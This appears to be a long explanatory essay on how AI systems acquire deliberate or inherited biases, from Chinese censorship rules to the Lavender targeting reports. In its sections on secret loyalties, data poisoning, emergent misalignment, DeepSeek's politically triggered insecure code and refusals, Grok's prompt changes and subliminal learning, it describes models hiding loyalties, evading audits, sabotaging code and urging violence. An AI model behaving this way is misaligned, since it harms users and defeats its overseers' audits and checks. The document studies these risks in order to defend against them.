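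Many of the 31 categories, such as terrorism, obscenity and breaches of privacy, would worry developers anywhere, but the largest group of risks concerns violations of core socialist values. A companion set of test questions, which a laboratory at Fudan University and a state standards institute released in 2024, puts "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" in that group. Developers use ordinary fine-tuning, except that the people who rate the model's answers reward political caution. Chinese engineers have compared the work to playing Whac-a-Mole against users' euphemisms. In tests, Chinese models often refuse such questions or repeat the official line.

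The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5 percent of harmless ones, much like the targets for a fraud screen. As with other rare traits, wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones. If 100 of every 10,000 questions concern forbidden subjects, a model that only just met the standard would refuse 95 of those and nearly 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than four-fifths of its refusals would be unnecessary. The true share could be higher or lower, because real users' harmless questions may differ from those in the test.

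Most of this skew affects topics rather than individuals, but the standard also allows for singling people out. It directs providers to set rules for users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful prompts, including temporary suspension of their accounts. Someone who keeps asking about demonstrations could lose access to the service.

China states its aim openly in published rules, and the models do what the rules require. But a user may not notice when a smooth answer leaves out the sensitive part. Ryan and colleagues consider intent the crucial difference between China and liberal democracies, where they think harm from AI typically comes from weak oversight, commercial incentives or inertia. They allow for exceptions, and Facebook's exclusion categories were surely one. The United States also has official views on how a model should lean. A 2025 executive order calls for systems "free from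 ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which also leaves a government to judge what counts as neutral. China's rules go much further, because they forbid specific subjects and make a model's release depend on compliance.

Enforcement has so far targeted more than political speech. In April 2025 China's internet regulator began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. *China announces nationwide campaign against AI misuse* (Cao, 2025) reported that the first phase dealt with illegal applications and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the second with offences such as impersonation. By late June the authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removed over 960,000 pieces of content, according to *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025). These totals do not show how many cases were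 political, and the campaign's declared focus was on abuses such as deepfakes. The follow-up campaign deals more directly with the models. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (Xinhua, 2026) announced four months of enforcement that would also examine whether large models had complied with registration requirements and had proper safety reviews.

### Secret loyalties

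A model could also have a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines this as a case where someone has intentionally caused the model to advance a particular actor's interests, and nobody has disclosed this to the people who run, audit or use it. The actor, called the principal, might be a state, a company or a single executive. For example, a ministry might use a language model to shortlist candidates for senior posts, without knowing that the model has been trained to mark down anyone who has criticised the head of the company that built it. If the model had picked up this habit by accident from flattering news coverage, it would be biased but would not have a secret loyalty.

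Loyalties could differ in when they operate and in what they make the model do. The simplest kind, which security researchers call a backdoor, makes the model take one fixed action when it meets one particular signal. The most complex kind makes the model look for opportunities in every conversation and judge for itself how best to help its principal. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks a general political lean as the least worrying kind of tampering, because an evaluator can reveal it by asking many questions on sensitive topics. A backdoor may stay inactive throughout such a test, and a loyal model with good judgement might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

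Researchers differ on who is most likely to do this. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk. It describes a scenario in which a chief executive has replaced the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the loyalty into its successors, some of which end up in the army, and no human employee has to know. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to tamper with models and insiders only moderately likely, given the risk of prosecution. But they single out executives, who can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence the reviews meant to catch them. The two rankings conflict less than they appear to, because Forethought asks who could use AI to seize power, while Banerjee and Aarne also count sabotage and cruder forms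 of tampering.

The evidence for secret loyalties comes from experiments. The research agenda cites Lamerton and Roger, who in 2026 gave small language models narrow loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models couldn't tell them from ordinary ones under realistic conditions, so passing such an audit is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has released a model with a secret loyalty, or that broad loyalties are feasible. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal, though they expected this could change soon.

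Most of the proposed safeguards try to ensure that no single person can alter a model unobserved:

- Developers would limit and log access to training, with no exemption for executives, and would keep records of where all the data came from.
- Outside auditors would examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, and would test whether it treats particular people or organisations unusually well.
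- Whoever runs the model would monitor its actions and block harmful ones, on the assumption that earlier checks may have missed something.
- Governments would buy from several suppliers, so that one compromised model could not control everything, and would get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier.

Banerjee and Aarne think the technical defences are badly underdeveloped. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that no single leader could remove others, such as government oversight.

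### Outsiders who poison the data

People outside a company can also tamper with its model by planting material where the company will probably collect it for training, which is called data poisoning. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and in 2025 users could exploit it to get past the resulting model's safety rules. In an experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that about 250 malicious documents could create a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Size therefore gives less protection than one might expect, since the planted documents can be a tiny share of a huge collection.

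An outsider who plants text for the system to train on has much less control than a trainer. The company's filters may remove the text, or it may have an unintended effect. Fine-tuning uses more selective data, mostly from private sources that usually only insiders can reach. An employee can also see how the filters work, and an executive may be able to change them.

When an outsider deliberately skews a system through its training data, the company that trains it may have been careless or entirely blameless. The company can protect itself against outsiders by screening its data and recording its sources. These measures do little to protect the public if the company itself wants the skew, because the company controls the screening.

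## Intended changes with unintended effects, and manipulation inherited from others

Trainers can change a model deliberately without foreseeing all the effects. A company might teach its model to avoid a political subject and find that the model also writes worse software for people connected with that subject. A company might also build a product on a model without knowing that another company had deliberately skewed it. Both cases involve a deliberate act, but it may harm people whom nobody meant to harm.

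### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on about 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole the assistant did not mention. None of the examples concerned violence or politics, but the fine-tuned model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

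The experiment's best-known figure is that 20 percent of the answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

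Betley's team also trained several copies for comparison. One trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, so flawed code alone can't have caused the effect. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was harming users who trusted it. Another copy was trained on examples in which the answers were insecure only when the request contained a particular trigger. It misbehaved only when it met that trigger, as a model with a backdoor does.

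One explanation is that training strengthens whatever makes the example answers more likely. That could be a habit of leaving security flaws in code, but it could also be a general tendency to act like someone who harms people, which would affect answers on other subjects too. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing accounts: fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful persona that the model learned in pretraining, the model may pick up the intent that the examples imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model, but it doesn't establish what that is.

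The effect is also less widespread across models than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code and measured the difference. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Both are very large Chinese models, but the researchers attribute the pattern to size. Given the opening of a sentence about being betrayed by someone, the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

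Misalignment appeared late in training. After 8 of its 40 steps, one DeepSeek run had learned 93 percent of the coding task with no detectable misalignment, but the model became much more misaligned after that. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable by-product of too much training. But to know when to stop, a trainer has to test for behaviour unrelated to the task, such as how a coding model answers questions about betrayal, and few would think to do that.

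Attempts to fix misaligned models have had mixed results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but much of that recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then reverse it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three remedies used in practice. All three lowered the rate of bad behaviour, but triggers, including entirely harmless prompts, could still bring some of it out.

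Domingues and colleagues propose a stricter definition. Fine-tuning must cause the bad behaviour to increase, both the prompts that elicit it and its content must fall outside the subject of the training, and it must not be merely a loss of ability. They tested eight models with 13 sets of training data on 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase. Some pairs of models had nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour but very different mixes of it, so an employer can't tell from a single score whether a misaligned model will discriminate.

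### Worse code for Tibet

The best-known possible case outside the laboratory is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security firm CrowdStrike tested whether the model wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each combined in turn with 121 system prompt phrases. These phrases identified whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91 percent of the time.

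Without any trigger, 19 percent of the programs were vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent were vulnerable. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the increase is 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points.

Each setting received 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. Some of that excess may be chance, because even if all 121 settings had a true rate of 19 percent, the highest could reach about 25 percent. The pattern across settings is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone. CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance would be unlikely to produce increases for those three in particular.

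In a separate trial, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked the model to build a website for a Uyghur community. The model produced an app with a sign-up form and an admin panel but no working login checks, so anyone could open the panel and read the members' data. About a third of the versions also stored passwords with weak protection or none. Requests for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. The flaws would put the site's members at risk, and those members might never learn which model had written the site.

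DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model. In its visible reasoning, the model sometimes noted that Falun Gong was sensitive, drew up a full plan for the code, and then declined to help. Chinese rules on political content call for developers to make their models refuse in roughly this way, but not to make them write insecure code.

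CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that emergent misalignment is a plausible explanation. Political training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association may have made its code worse. That would be an unplanned effect of a deliberate change. But in Betley's experiment the order was reversed, with training on bad code leading to bad behaviour in general, so the analogy needs its own test. Sabotage and emergent misalignment are also not the only possible explanations, because an odd prompt alone can make a model write worse code.

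| Explanation | What the triggers should produce | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Working programs with hidden holes that an attacker can use | Training files that pair the trigger words with flawed code |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers in other tasks too, such as medical advice | The gap appears in a clean model after political training alone |
| Loss of skill | More mistakes of every kind, including harmless ones | Equally unusual but politically neutral names produce the same gap |

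DeepSeek could do most to settle the matter by releasing versions of the model from before and after its political training. If the earlier version already showed the gap, political training could not be the cause. Outsiders could run the experiment in the second row on another open model, provided they also trained a copy to refuse questions about something harmless, such as football clubs. If that copy wrote insecure code for football clubs, refusal training in general would be the cause. CrowdStrike's settings already included one useful comparison, code for an organisation run by the Islamic State, but the company gives no separate figure for it.

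In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a financial institution in Tibet was not valid, which counts against sabotage because a program that doesn't run is no use to an attacker. The invalid code also suggests a loss of skill, which the definition from Domingues and colleagues excludes from emergent misalignment. Another large DeepSeek model was susceptible in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, which makes CrowdStrike's suggestion somewhat more plausible, but that model had been trained on insecure code and, as far as anyone knows, R1 had not.

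*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a related test by Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of Chinese models. Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. It then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits, so the results did not depend on a language model's opinion. Apps for an American defence contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. The gaps disappeared after Hirundo altered the model to remove its political alignment.

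Luria describes the result as proof that the weakness lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the result holds up, it also links the weakness to the political training. But it can't show whether the weakness was accidental or deliberate, because stopping the model from reacting to the words "Hong Kong democracy" would remove a planted backdoor as well as an accidental association. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team by 1 November.

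Both companies have something to gain. CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them under its findings, and Hirundo gives away its modified model as a sample of what it sells. These interests don't justify dismissing the measurements, but they are a reason to want someone else to repeat them, particularly since CrowdStrike presents its most striking setting first. Others could do this because the models are public.

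### Grok's changed instructions

The cause of a sudden change is easier to find when it is in a system prompt, because people can read the prompt. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, went wrong twice in 2025 after someone changed its instructions.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt early that morning, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock. Critics noted that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had repeatedly promoted the claim that white people there were being persecuted. They also noted that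 in February xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

If xAI's account is true, someone deliberately skewed Grok, but the company did not. The definition of manipulation used so far covers data, labels and training, but not prompts. It makes sense to extend it to them, since an instruction to push a political claim serves the same purpose as training examples that teach it. Whoever wrote the instruction probably did not want Grok to bring up the claim when asked about baseball, and this unintended effect made the skew obvious within hours.

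In July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours and, the company said, had nothing to do with the underlying language model. It had restored old instructions for Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. Musk said the bot had been too compliant and too eager to please.

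The historian Angus Johnston called this explanation easily falsified, because Grok had raised the antisemitic theme itself in one of the most widely shared exchanges, with no bigoted post before it. Critics also pointed out that Musk had complained for weeks that Grok's answers were too left-wing and had announced an improved version days before. The prompts that xAI had published since May included another new instruction, which was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

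These accounts differ on how far the result departed from what xAI wanted. Nobody has produced evidence that the company wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and it removed the posts. But it had chosen to make the bot less restrained, and a bot that draws on posts from X and is instructed to be provocative may well repeat the worst users' posts. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, that looks like recklessness if someone at xAI saw the risk and went ahead, and negligence if nobody did. Calling the event a coding error does not settle which it was.

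The July case also resembles emergent misalignment, since a modest change to the model's manner led to hatred of a particular group. But the change came from instructions rather than training, so xAI could end the episode by deleting them, whereas a company whose model had become misaligned in training would have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

### A skew passed down through a foundation model

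A company that fine-tunes someone else's foundation model starts with everything the model has already learned. A common and cheap method of fine-tuning, called LoRA, shows why so much of this survives. A model consists largely of tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA.

Here B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 8, fine-tuning adjusts about 65,000 numbers while nearly 17 million stay fixed. The correction makes the model better at the examples the company supplies. If none of those examples concerns Xinjiang, nothing in the training pushes the model away from what it already learned about Xinjiang. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number but has the same limitation,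 because it also corrects only the errors that show up on its examples.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained still gave answers in line with Chinese political orthodoxy. The skew began as manipulation, because Chinese law required it, and the Japanese companies' customers received it in a product from a domestic firm. This is inherited manipulation if the companies did not notice the skew.

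The consequences may be more serious when a model makes decisions. A decision model receives a question and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each, which other software acts on. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes one that Microsoft offers for sorting, prioritising and checking tasks. Given a job description and a CV, such a model might return a 70 percent probability for "hire" and 30 percent for "reject". It writes no explanation that might show what influenced the result.

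In November 2026 Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih reported in The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that decision models with a Chinese foundation are biased towards the Communist Party's politics, even when Western companies make them. IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026) summarises their findings. The models tended not to choose job candidates whose interests included supporting independence for Xinjiang, and were likely to remove jokes about President Xi Jinping when moderating a discussion board. Many companies had used Alibaba's Qwen as the foundation because it was cheap and available.

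IANS gives no figures or details of the method, so its summary can't show how large the effect on candidates was. A convincing test would use pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the candidate supports independence for Xinjiang or for somewhere else, such as Scotland or Catalonia. If the model marked down both equally, its bias would be against political activists in general. IANS also mentions a British recruitment start-up that screens candidates with a decision model called Jev, from the San Francisco company TypeSafe. This shows employers use such models for hiring, but IANS does not say Jev is built on Qwen.

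More detailed measurements come, again, from Hirundo. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, used 496 pairs of requests, each matching a request about China with one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The models rated how strongly each request should be restricted, on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's decision model rated the two sides almost alike, with a gap of −0.2 points, and Google's had a gap of 5.1. Of 17 products built on Qwen, 16 had gaps between 10.1 and 23.1. These four share the same version of Qwen, with 27 billion parameters:

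| Product | Company | Gap | Gap after Hirundo's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | vLLM Semantic Router | 23.1 | 9.7 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 | Perplexity | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| AutoTrust-Decider-Pro-27B | AutoTrust | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| clef | Cloudflare | 10.1 | 4.5 |

A gap of this size can change the outcome. If software blocks every request that scores above 50, a 16-point gap can raise a request from 40 to 56, and the user gets no answer. The test used requests, not job candidates, so the same gap may not appear in hiring.

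Leybovich argues that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the vendors' own data, because patching only the Qwen part reduced the gap by 46 to 82 percent in every product that had a substantial one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a patch made to counteract restrictions on Chinese subjects might work wherever the restrictions came from. A better test would build one decision model on Qwen and another on a Western foundation model, train both on the same vendor's data, and compare them.

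Leybovich's own results also suggest that vendors affect the size of the gap. D3's gap was more than twice as large as clef's, though products on the same foundation should have similar gaps if vendors only pass on its skew. Among the smallest models, joey-1 from Base Labs had a gap of 1.3, while StartLux's product on the same version of Qwen had one of 11.0. Joey-1 was also more accurate. Each product ran with its vendor's settings, so either those settings or the vendors' training must have strengthened or weakened the skew.

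Chinese foundation models also differ from one another. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and found that some Chinese models gave answers critical of the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, answered a question about whether China violates human rights with a plain yes. A buyer who avoids every Chinese model may therefore reject some with little skew. Checking only where the final product was made may also miss a large skew inherited from the model underneath.

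### Traits passed on through numbers

A trainer can also inherit a model's skew without building on that model, by using its output as training data. Developers often do this to make a small model imitate a large one, a practice called distillation. CrowdStrike tested a version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that had been trained on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The Llama version showed largely the same weaknesses around political triggers as the full DeepSeek model, often in more extreme form.

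In principle someone could have looked for it in that text. An experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggests that this won't always work. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed in their own study:

1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
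3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, although no person could find that animal in the numbers. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning. When they used a misaligned teacher, its student became misaligned too.

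The likely explanation is that a preference slightly changes which digits the teacher chooses. A student with the same starting weights can match those digits most easily by changing in the same direction as the teacher, so it acquires the preference too. Cloud's team proved a version of this for a single small training step. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if training skips the digits on which teacher and student would choose differently. As this explanation predicts, Cloud's team did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, which is its most important limit. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain the distilled Llama, whose base differs from DeepSeek's. The Llama more probably learned from the content of the answers.

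Nief and colleagues found further limits by training student models on 10,000 lists each. When the teacher model had a preference for wolves, they measured how often the student's answers mentioned a wolf.

| Student's training and test | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| LoRA of rank 32, same system prompt in training and test | 50.4% |
| LoRA of rank 32, tested with a ChatGPT system prompt | 19.9% |
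| LoRA of rank 32, tested with no system prompt | 12.9% |
| LoRA of rank 2, same system prompt | 1.0% |

The preference mostly vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation changed. It was weak or absent when the LoRA matrices were too thin or too wide, and disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the student's weights. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of one training method and too unstable to be a dependable channel. Someone trying to secretly pass a prejudice to a rival's model would therefore have trouble relying on it.

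The finding is less comforting for a company that might inherit such a trait by accident, because LoRA is widely used and a product usually runs with the system prompt its developers had in mind when they trained it. But the known experiments concern animals, trees, bands and general misalignment. It is still an extrapolation to say that a dislike of some group of people could pass through a file of numbers and survive into a tool that ranks job applicants.

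### Whose intention counts

Suppose a decision model gives a low score to an applicant who campaigns for Uyghur independence, and a British employer rejects her because of it. The employer bought the model from a vendor, which built it on Qwen. Neither knew of any political skew. Alibaba trained Qwen to respect limits on political speech, as the Chinese state required.

The skew was introduced deliberately, so the cause is inherited manipulation. But the people who introduced it may not have intended what happened to her. A rule against content that undermines national unity is meant to control what models tell the public, and there is no evidence that anyone in Beijing or at Alibaba wanted a model to turn down job applicants in Britain. If nobody did, her case is both inherited manipulation and an unintended effect of an intended change.

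Alibaba's purpose can't make the employer a manipulator. The employer's own state of mind depends on what it knew and could have checked, just as if the skew had come from careless web scraping. A small firm that bought a finished tool and had no means of testing it may be blameless. The vendor has less excuse, because it chose the foundation and could have run matched pairs of CVs before the launch. The large difference between joey-1 and StartLux's product also suggests that vendors have some influence over the result. Pleading ignorance has become harder since November 2026. A vendor that has read the published measurements and sells the same product for hiring without testing it is knowingly risking other people's jobs.

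A vendor must run the same test whether the skew was planted or accidental, but the origin affects whether the skew is likely to return. A supplier that finds an accidental bias in its model has good reason to remove it from the next version. Alibaba, however, has to satisfy the same political rules with each new Qwen it offers to the Chinese public, so a vendor that has patched one version should expect to find the skew again when it upgrades.

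## Selecting people for attack: the Lavender reports and the Minab strike

Lavender, a program that the Israeli military has reportedly used to find suspected militants in Gaza, appears to combine a badly chosen label, ordinary prediction error and deliberate orders. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous soldiers, and the military disputes it.

### What the officers described

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, gave the first public account of the Lavender system. The two publications also shared the material with the Guardian. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing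 of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

Lavender appears to use positive-unlabelled learning, according to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with Woodcock and Rehak (2026) about their research on Lavender. Training starts with a small number of confirmed militants and no labels for anyone else. The program looks for what the confirmed militants have in common in data such as phone locations, payments and family ties, then scores everyone by how closely they resemble those militants.

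Such a program can directly estimate only how likely a person with records x is to be among the known militants. If those are a random sample of all militants, then

P(known | x) = P(known | militant) × P(militant | x).

If the army has already identified one militant in five, someone whose records give a 10 percent chance of being a known militant has a 50 percent chance of being a militant. But an army can only guess how many militants it has not identified, and the known ones are hardly a random sample, since they are mostly people Israeli intelligence was already watching. A high score may therefore partly mean that a person resembles those people.

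The formula also assumes that everyone in the "known" group is a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who do rescue and firefighting work, in the training data. The source worried that this made the program more likely to pick out civilians.

The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90 percent had been identified correctly. The army then gave sweeping approval to use the lists, without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and signalled when they came home. The army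 often bombed them there at night, with their families present. According to the officers, in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, 50 analysts would need more than nine weeks, and the army was in a hurry. According to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay, it said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That is more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, and nearly three times the daily rate, at the least. (These totals cover targets of every kind, including buildings.)

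### The denial, and what has come out since

Fortune (2024) reported that the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. A military spokesman said that the database helps analysts without replacing them, and that directives require analysts to assess each target independently.

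Some of this dispute is about words. A database that combines sources can also rank people, and so can a spreadsheet. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which describes Lavender as a ranking tool, notes that Israel has likened it to a glorified Excel sheet. UPI (2024) pointed out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members is in effect a list of potential targets. The denial of prediction is more substantial, but it fits poorly with a talk on using data science to find militants, which a senior Israeli officer gave at Tel Aviv University about a year before the Guardian reported it in April 2024.

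Both sides say that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about how much that person did. The directives set out what analysts were supposed to do, and the officers' accounts are evidence of how some of them worked in practice.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 in a documentary whose directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *‘NAZA’*). Officers in the film described an AI-assisted system that drew on data from thousands of hacked phones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. The military replied that it had not approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, let AI select targets or ignored the outcomes of strikes (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

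The film's 24 witnesses are stronger evidence than the 2024 report's six, but the film is only partly independent of that report, because Abraham worked on both and the directors had already published some of the soldiers' testimony as articles. Nobody outside the military is known to have examined the program, its training data or the sample behind the 90 percent figure. It seems safe to say that Lavender exists and helps analysts find suspected militants, since the military's own description comes close to that, but the numbers still depend on the officers' testimony.

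### What a 10 percent error means

If 10 percent of the 37,000 were wrongly identified, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it and 33,300 who did, which is a precision of 90 percent in the terms used for fraud screens. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths. The figure is also uncertain because the error rate comes from a sample. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate between about 7 and 13 percent, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 people.

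The 10 percent error rate does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. If Gaza had 35,000 militants, the list included 95 percent of them and missed 1,700. If it had 60,000, the same list with the same error rate missed 26,700. To estimate the misses, the army would have had to investigate people Lavender had *not* marked, but it sampled only people Lavender had marked.

An error rate also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. One officer told Abraham that when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose this added 10,000 names and 30 percent of them were wrong. The list would then have 6,700 wrong names out of 47,000, or 14 percent. An officer who still quoted the error rate from the original sample would understate the risk.

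The label also determines what counts as an error. If the staff who checked the sample defined "operative" as loosely as the trainers did, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as a correct identification. If one in ten of the 33,300 "correct" identifications were of this kind, a total of 7,030 people, or 19 percent of the list, would have been wrongly included. Tests that checked the American health software against costs had the same weakness.

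### Sorting the causes

Taking the officers' account as true for the sake of argument, its elements have different causes.

| Element | Cause | Would accurate data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil defence workers labelled as operatives | The trainers' choice of label | Yes, with a stricter label |
| Innocent people who share militants' habits | System effect | No |
| About 10 percent of marked people wrongly identified | A mixture of the two above, and perhaps faulty records | Only in part |
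| Threshold, short checks, strikes on homes, permitted deaths | Commanders' and officers' decisions | No |

Somebody chose the label, but there is little sign that they did so to harm civil defence workers. One officer told Abraham that when the army defined operatives more broadly, the program began to flag civil defence workers and police officers, and that it would be a shame to waste bombs on them. People who wanted to target them would not talk that way. This is unexamined bias if the trainers never considered the label's effect, but is better described as recklessness if the source's objection reached them and they went ahead. Abraham's report does not establish which it was.

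A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives changing phones and moving house often as examples of clues that could raise a person's score. Whether Lavender used these clues is unknown. Militants may well change phones to avoid surveillance, and every record of it may be true, but other people change phones because they are poor or have lost one. War makes the clue less reliable. Suppose 80 percent of militants changed phones in the past few months and only 5 percent of other residents did. A militant is then 16 times as likely as anyone else to show the pattern. If bombing and flight raise the figure for other residents to 50 percent, a militant is only 1.6 times as likely to show it. A program that learned the pattern in quieter times will then mark many displaced civilians.

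Any such classifier would make some errors, especially one looking for a rare trait among some two million people. That explains why the list contained innocent people, but not why the army considered a 10 percent error rate acceptable for bombing people in their homes after a 20-second check. An office that used the same list to decide whom to investigate further would have made the same errors without killing anyone.

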